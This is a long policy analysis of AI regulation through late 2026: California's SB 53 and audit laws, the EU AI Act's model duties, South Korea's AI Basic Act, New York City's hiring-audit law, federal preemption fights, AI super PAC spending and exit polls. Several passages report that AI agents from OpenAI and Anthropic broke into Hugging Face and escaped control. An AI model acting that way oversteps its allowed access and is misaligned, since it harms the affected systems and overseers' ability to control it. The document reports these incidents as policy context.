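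A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that, by their estimate, SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". If that is right, the veto deprived auditors of that time to learn the work. But SB 1047 might have been repealed or tied up in court, as Colorado's law was. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto it, said after the break-in that they didn't regret doing so. Khanna still thought the federal government should make the rules.

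Even lawmakers find it hard to judge whether companies are complying on paper. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Some companies had visibly prepared. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework in December 2025. But in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.

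The state also makes public very little of the information it collects. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the emergency office publishes only a yearly summary that names no companies. The first summary is due in 2027. After the law took effect, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead.

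Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. In principle, this lets the state see what happens before release, which the EU's rules barely cover. But a summary of a company's own assessment is unlikely to reveal a risk the company has missed.

California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as saying that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes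 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says that it has been open about the problem and that the suit singles it out for something every major laboratory has found.

The lawsuit is evidence that a state can enforce some obligations without a special AI statute, since general law already lets it act after harm has occurred. General law is much less clear about what developers must do beforehand, and a court may take years to decide. SB 53 could still help the state indirectly, because the state can compare a company's conduct with the written standard in its published framework. So far, no public evidence shows that SB 53 has made any developer safer.

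### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU postponed its high-risk rules, but its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

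The code of practice, published in July 2025, has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is considerably more demanding than SB 53. A signatory evaluates its model, usually with help from independent outside evaluators, and reports the results to the AI Office when the model goes on sale. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

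About two dozen companies signed the code at first, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of them was a Chinese developer. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Most large developers probably saw little to gain by refusing, since the Act would still apply to them.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the EU, calls supervision during the year without fines very cooperative. But according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of the AI Office's first formal requests went to more than 30 companies that still hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data and hadn't joined its informal talks on compliance. The duty to publish summaries had applied for a year by then, though the later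 deadline may have applied to some of their models.

The other requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models. They covered how companies protect their models against theft and tampering, whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how companies monitor them after release. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, five days later than Mätzler does. The questions cover what an inspector would want to know about safe conduct, but the answers aren't public.

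Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. If the AI Office loses that argument, the Act, which is the strictest AI statute in force, will barely apply to the most serious AI incident of the year.

The office's sources of information are also uneven. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that members of the public can't use the new complaints tool for breaches of the model duties. Companies that build products on another company's model can report these breaches, and employees can do so anonymously. Employees are probably the best source on a laboratory's internal tests, because nobody else sees those tests. The same article quotes Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive, who expects more corrective orders than large fines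 in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine would.

On paper, the largest developers comply well, while compliance among smaller ones is patchy. No one knows whether the duties have made anyone safer. OpenAI's agents got out a year after it signed the code, but the code may have prevented other incidents.

### South Korea's long grace period

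South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* divides the Act's duties into three areas: safety measures for the most powerful models, oversight of "high-impact" systems in sectors such as energy, transport and finance, and labels on AI-generated content.

Two of the law's three areas covered hardly anyone at first. The law identifies powerful models by technical criteria such as the computing used in training, and the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met them. The government also counted only fully automated systems as high-impact and knew of none in use in the country, though it said highly autonomous cars might qualify later. Only the labelling duty clearly applied to companies from the first day. Foreign companies above certain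 sizes must also appoint a local representative, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) named OpenAI and Google as the two required to do so.

The government said it would not carry out fact-finding investigations or impose sanctions for at least a year, and would run a help desk for companies instead. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,300. This is far below the EU's maximum fine, which is at least €15 million for a large developer.

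Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, cites a survey of 101 South Korean AI start-ups by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, in which 98% had no system for complying with the law and nearly half didn't know its details. The start-ups complained that the law's wording was vague. A company unsure whether its product is high-impact can ask the science ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can take another 30. The Startup Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, and many of the start-ups may have had few duties to comply with.

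Mok thinks South Korea was rash to go first with its AI Act, because it couldn't learn from other countries' mistakes. He compares the Act with the country's earlier requirement that people register their real names before posting on large websites. The Constitutional Court struck that rule down in 2012, but it did so because the rule restricted free speech, which would have been a defect whenever the rule was adopted. The AI Act is also much easier to correct at this stage, since hardly anyone has had to change anything because of it.

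The government can extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions, so fines could start on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Because officials are not investigating, they aren't collecting evidence of whether companies have used the year to prepare. Calls to the help desk may show them which parts of the law confuse people, but companies that ignore the law have little reason to call.

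The Act's safety duty for powerful models is much like an if-then commitment triggered mainly by computing power. This design made it easy to pass, as Karnofsky would predict. The duty will not really test the approach until a model crosses the threshold and its developer has something to lose.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has had an AI mandate in force longer than any of these governments. The council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023 after two postponements. The law deals with discrimination rather than catastrophes, but it was the first anywhere to require independent audits of commercial AI systems.

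An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants in the city that it uses the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex and by race or ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

For example, if the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer can therefore report 0.5 and keep using the software, although it might then face a lawsuit under other laws.

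For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites for compliance with the law. Only 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, uses no such software, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its software.

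Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using it or decided that the law didn't apply to them. The published audits don't show which explanation is right, so they are poor evidence that the law has made hiring fairer.

New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in about two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part, especially if the employer hasn't disclosed it, which helps explain the low number. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's information line, three-quarters were misrouted. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem,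 while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

Local Law 144 is legally secure but weak in practice. Employers had little reason to campaign for its repeal, since they could mostly decide whether it covered them, and the fine for a first violation was at most $500. The law lacked a regulator that went looking for violations. A shortage of auditors doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty, since firms soon began offering audits. The frontier AI laws could fail in the same way if they let developers decide which incidents are serious enough to report.

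### From optional auditors to compulsory audits

None of these laws has yet imposed a heavy burden on a company that resisted it, so their survival doesn't show that a strict mandate would survive. The next round of state laws may come closer to testing that, because it focuses on requiring outside checks.

In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law requires companies to use these verifiers or auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered agencies to implement both laws faster and asked a panel of four experts what else the state should do.

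The panel's recommendations of 18 November bring back much of SB 1047. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards and would require independent testing during training as well as before release. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours.

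Wiener predicted in February that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). They returned to the agenda sooner, more because of the incidents than because of any institution California had built in the meantime. As with American drug law in 1937, the stricter proposal already existed when something went wrong. But the two auditor laws could make the proposal easier to carry out, since the state would not have to create an auditing profession and require companies to use it at the same time.

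The panel also addressed who chooses the auditor, a question Local Law 144 left open. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. The panel suggested licensing auditors and having the state consider assigning them to companies. Independence will be difficult even then, because few people know the subject. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists where its contributors went afterward. Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic, and Ball is at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, moved to the state office that receives the incident reports.

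These are still recommendations. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes over in January. During his campaign he supported public funding for a state computing cluster, one of the smaller proposals, but he may not support compulsory audits.

Illinois is one of the three states that have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its SB 315 requires audits from 2028, which gives auditors about a year to prepare. Some of them may come from California's register. If too few are qualified by then, Illinois will have to accept weak audits or postpone the date, as the EU did when its standards were late.

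## Political opposition to AI mandates in the United States, 2024 to 2026

While states were writing their AI laws, politicians in Washington tried four times to override them. A backlash against AI mandates should be easiest to see in these attempts, since one federal provision could cancel many state laws at once. But preemption isn't always backlash, and what politicians proposed to replace state rules with changed a good deal between 2025 and 2026.

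### From a ten-year moratorium to a three-year trade

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium was backlash in the sense used here because it came with no federal safety rules. Its breadth helped to defeat it, since it would have blocked far more than frontier safety laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted states to stay free to protect children and musicians, and seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their powers. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The moratorium had more support than that margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost.

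House Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the defence bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so it can carry provisions that would fail alone. Trump supported the idea, but members of both parties objected and the final text left it out.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, so this one created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department later supported xAI's case against Colorado. The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme's funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

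The fourth attempt offered supporters of regulation something in return. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, and violations could have cost $1 million a day. The draft would also have established the former AI Safety Institute in law, with $300 million over three years.

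On paper this was stricter than California's SB 53, which requires no audits. The audit and transparency duties and the limits on the states would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The shared expiry date might have made the duties more likely to be renewed. If everything lapsed, states could presumably have enforced their own laws again, so companies that wanted one national rulebook would have had a reason to support renewing the audits too.

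Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO union federation and other groups criticised its preemption provision (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AI regulation, said the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that his group had already launched advertisements in Trahan's home state opposing preemption. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

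People who want stricter AI rules strongly opposed a federal proposal that included compulsory audits. They objected to its override of state laws, not to the audits. Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into smaller bills, and on 23 July they introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, which would still override state laws on AI development for three years.

### What the election money achieved

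The fight over state laws spread to congressional elections. Most of the money came through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the main network of super PACs in favour of light regulation, launched in August 2025, soon after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife were also large donors. A rival network, Public First, which Carson helped found, got much of its money from Anthropic.

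NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story, gives their results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under one national rulebook | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Two of Leading the Future's races were undecided when Bloomberg counted, and its candidate later lost one of them, the Senate race in Mississippi. The spending totals are also uncertain. The writer Molly White's tracker counted only $79 million from AI super PACs, but it was limited to House and Senate races, and Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Florida's election for governor.

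Leading the Future's win rate of 85% is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave mostly to candidates in safe seats. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, had done the same. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November. That count combines the two industries, and crypto spent about twice as much as AI, so it only roughly indicates how the AI committees did.

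The biggest contest between the two AI networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. State legislators might conclude that writing an AI safety law endangers their careers, which is presumably what Leading the Future wanted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give the network an opponent of the law. Public First also backed Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law, and both won seats in the House.

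The attack on Bores also caused trouble for its funders. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Both networks then largely avoided contested races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

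The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. Graham may well have lost for other reasons, since Republicans did badly almost everywhere.

Campaign money doesn't guarantee a politician's agreement. Byron Donalds won Florida's governorship with support from the Leading the Future network, then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. But a lobby needs fewer allies to block a federal bill than to pass one, because either chamber can reject it or the president can veto it. The incumbents Leading the Future supports in safe seats may therefore be more useful to it than the competitive races suggest.

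### Pressure for a law and the president's resistance

The July break-in at Hugging Face gave Congress a concrete example of an AI system out of control. News of OpenAI's part in it broke the same week Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but criticized people for largely treating the incident as a mistake to learn from rather than a reason for new laws.

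In September, OpenAI called for binding national rules and promised to support state laws in the meantime, although its president, Brockman, had just helped pay for a campaign against an author of one of those laws. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donation may not have reflected company policy, but senators would have had reason to be confused about what OpenAI wanted.

Trump called the concerns a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police". In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but doubted it would advance soon. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, about two months after the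 break-in. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a narrow bill to require a shutdown mechanism that the companies would control. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms. Two weeks later Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord with the companies instead.

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of Congress. By 1 December, they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats also held 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011.

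### What voters told the exit polls

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The wording makes it hard to tell whether these voters wanted AI legislation, because someone who had never thought about a rogue AI model, but whose electricity bill had gone up, could reasonably have answered yes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the factor in the poll as "AI data centers", which covers only the buildings.

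The figure also combines two answers, and far fewer voters chose the stronger one. In CNN's poll, fewer than three in ten people who voted for a Democratic House candidate called "AI data centers" crucial to their vote, compared with 62% for government corruption and 59% for the cost of living. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* also lists the choices CNN offered when it asked for the nation's top issue: the economy, the state of democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration. AI wasn't an option, so we can't tell how many people would have picked it.

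In the same poll, 88% of these Democratic voters opposed a data centre in their community and 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society, so at least 23% opposed the data centre without expecting AI to be mostly harmful. CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to reject a local data centre. But CBS had earlier traced the opposition to worries about the environment and local resources, which testing models before release would not address.

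NBC's exit poll included a question about AI itself, and two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. Even this result doesn't show how many were thinking about safety, because they might have had jobs, children's use of chatbots or political power in mind. None of these questions was about testing, audits or incident reports.

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. Congress has also moved faster on data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from data centres' electricity costs. If politicians can satisfy worried voters this way, they may feel less need to pass a law on model safety.

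The polls are evidence against the claim that the public dislikes AI mandates. In an October survey reported by National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. Respondents give up nothing by expressing such support, but the public has not revolted against rules on AI developers as it did against the seat-belt interlock.

### The bills now in play

Members of both parties have proposed federal AI rules that range from published plans to an outright ban:

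| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Federal standards framework | Cantwell (D) | Set enforceable standards, with independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports |
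| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Make developers able to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it |
| Advanced AI testing bill | Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Create a government programme in the Energy Department to test advanced models |
| CLAIM Act, draft | Trahan (D) | Make developers liable when AI does harm in a way that would be illegal for a person |
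| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a safety agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the bipartisan bills, with eleven co-sponsors by mid-November. In September, Obernolte told a conference that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan began rewriting the bill after the election. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe, her new version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

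These changes meet the main objection to the June draft by letting states go further than Congress again, but they also remove much of what industry was getting in return for accepting audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the new version by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

She can probably pass it through the House on Democratic votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so she would need four Republicans there even if all 56 members on the Democratic side agreed. Leading the Future's spokesman made this point straight after the election. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everybody votes and no Democrat defects. The version Democrats like best may therefore have the least chance of becoming law.

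*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the threat of a veto on the grounds that it will push Congress towards lighter rules. To avoid a veto, Democrats could attach AI provisions to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill. Republicans tried this in 2025 with preemption of state AI laws and failed, though they had less public support for preemption than Democrats would have for AI provisions.

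Democrats aren't united either. National Law Review reports that they disagree about licences, liability and taxes, and that some want AI companies to hold a federal charter, as banks do. They are also arguing about who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but incoming committee leaders want to protect their jurisdictions and are lobbying against one. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus may help Democrats agree, though a caucus can't send a bill to the floor.

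Some of what these bills would achieve doesn't need the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, though companies can ignore that request for now. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena documents and testimony from companies. Subpoenas would be harder to ignore and might produce some of the evidence that companies have kept to themselves.

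A broad federal override of state AI laws now looks unlikely. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to prohibit it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) also cites Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate committee responsible for AI and has opposed overriding state laws.

### Did early safety bills cause the opposition?

Leicht's account of SB 1047 suggests that ambitious early bills created the opposition. If so, the opposition should have appeared after those bills and focused on them. Some of it fits this pattern. Leading the Future launched two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, and its most expensive attack was on a man who had helped to write one of those laws.

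But there is little sign that a milder approach met less resistance. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked simple disclosure laws along with strict ones. Leading the Future spent its $8.1 million against Bores after New York had weakened the RAISE Act until it resembled SB 53. Some early opponents have also come to support strict mandates. Representative Ro Khanna urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, but he now plans a federal bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. Though he is only one politician, his case doesn't fit the idea that a failed bill creates permanent opposition.

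Commercial interest explains the political spending better. Crypto companies had already built Fairshake without any AI safety bill to provoke them, and Leading the Future copied its methods and hired one of its former spokesmen. Companies and investors with this much at stake would probably have organised against the first costly rule anyway. The trade associations' support for the June draft is also consistent with commercial interest, since they could accept audits in return for a single national rulebook. However, commercial interest doesn't push every company in the same direction. Anthropic competes in the same market as OpenAI, yet it helped to fund the side that spent more. Its donations are consistent with believing in the rules or with expecting them to cost it less than they would cost its rivals.

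The change of party in the White House best explains what presidents did, but it explains much less about everyone else. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, sought preemption three times in 2025 and still resisted a law after the incidents of 2026. Yet Republican senators voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium, and Josh Hawley has co-written some of the tougher bills. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both the governor who vetoed SB 1047 and the governor who wanted Colorado's law changed were Democrats.

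It seems most likely that commercial interest would have produced an organised opposition even without the early bills, but that the bills influenced when it appeared and whom it attacked. Party politics then gave it an ally in the White House. The bills, the money and the change of president came within about a year of one another, in one country, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. Waiting to legislate might have delayed Leading the Future, but it is unlikely to have reduced Andreessen and Horowitz's wealth or their opposition to regulation.

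### Incidents or earlier groundwork?

Much of the shift towards mandates came before July 2026. The Annenberg survey, taken before the summer's incidents, found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little on AI. In October, 66% of voters in the other survey wanted more regulation. The questions and samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the incidents transformed public opinion. The incidents may have strengthened views people already held, which neither figure would show.

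The main legislative ideas also predate the break-in. Obernolte and Trahan published their plan for audits and incident reports six weeks before it became public, and analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought the plan's rules for frontier developers drew on the California, New York and Illinois laws. The FRONTIER Act was ready to introduce two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Without the state laws, Congress might have spent the autumn working out what to require.

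The incidents did more to change the behaviour of companies and politicians. OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 and called for national rules only after the break-in. Cantwell's framework would require developers to report events including the loss of control over AI agents, which happened more than once that summer. Yet by mid-September Congress had not passed a frontier safety bill or even held a floor vote on one. In 1938 Congress passed a new drug law within nine months of the elixir poisonings, but those had killed about a hundred people, and Roosevelt was willing to sign the bill.

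CBS News (2026) found that voters were mostly judging Trump and the economy, and neither the incidents nor the groundwork gave Democrats their majorities. The election still did more than anything else that year to protect state AI laws from a federal override, but another election could remove that protection.
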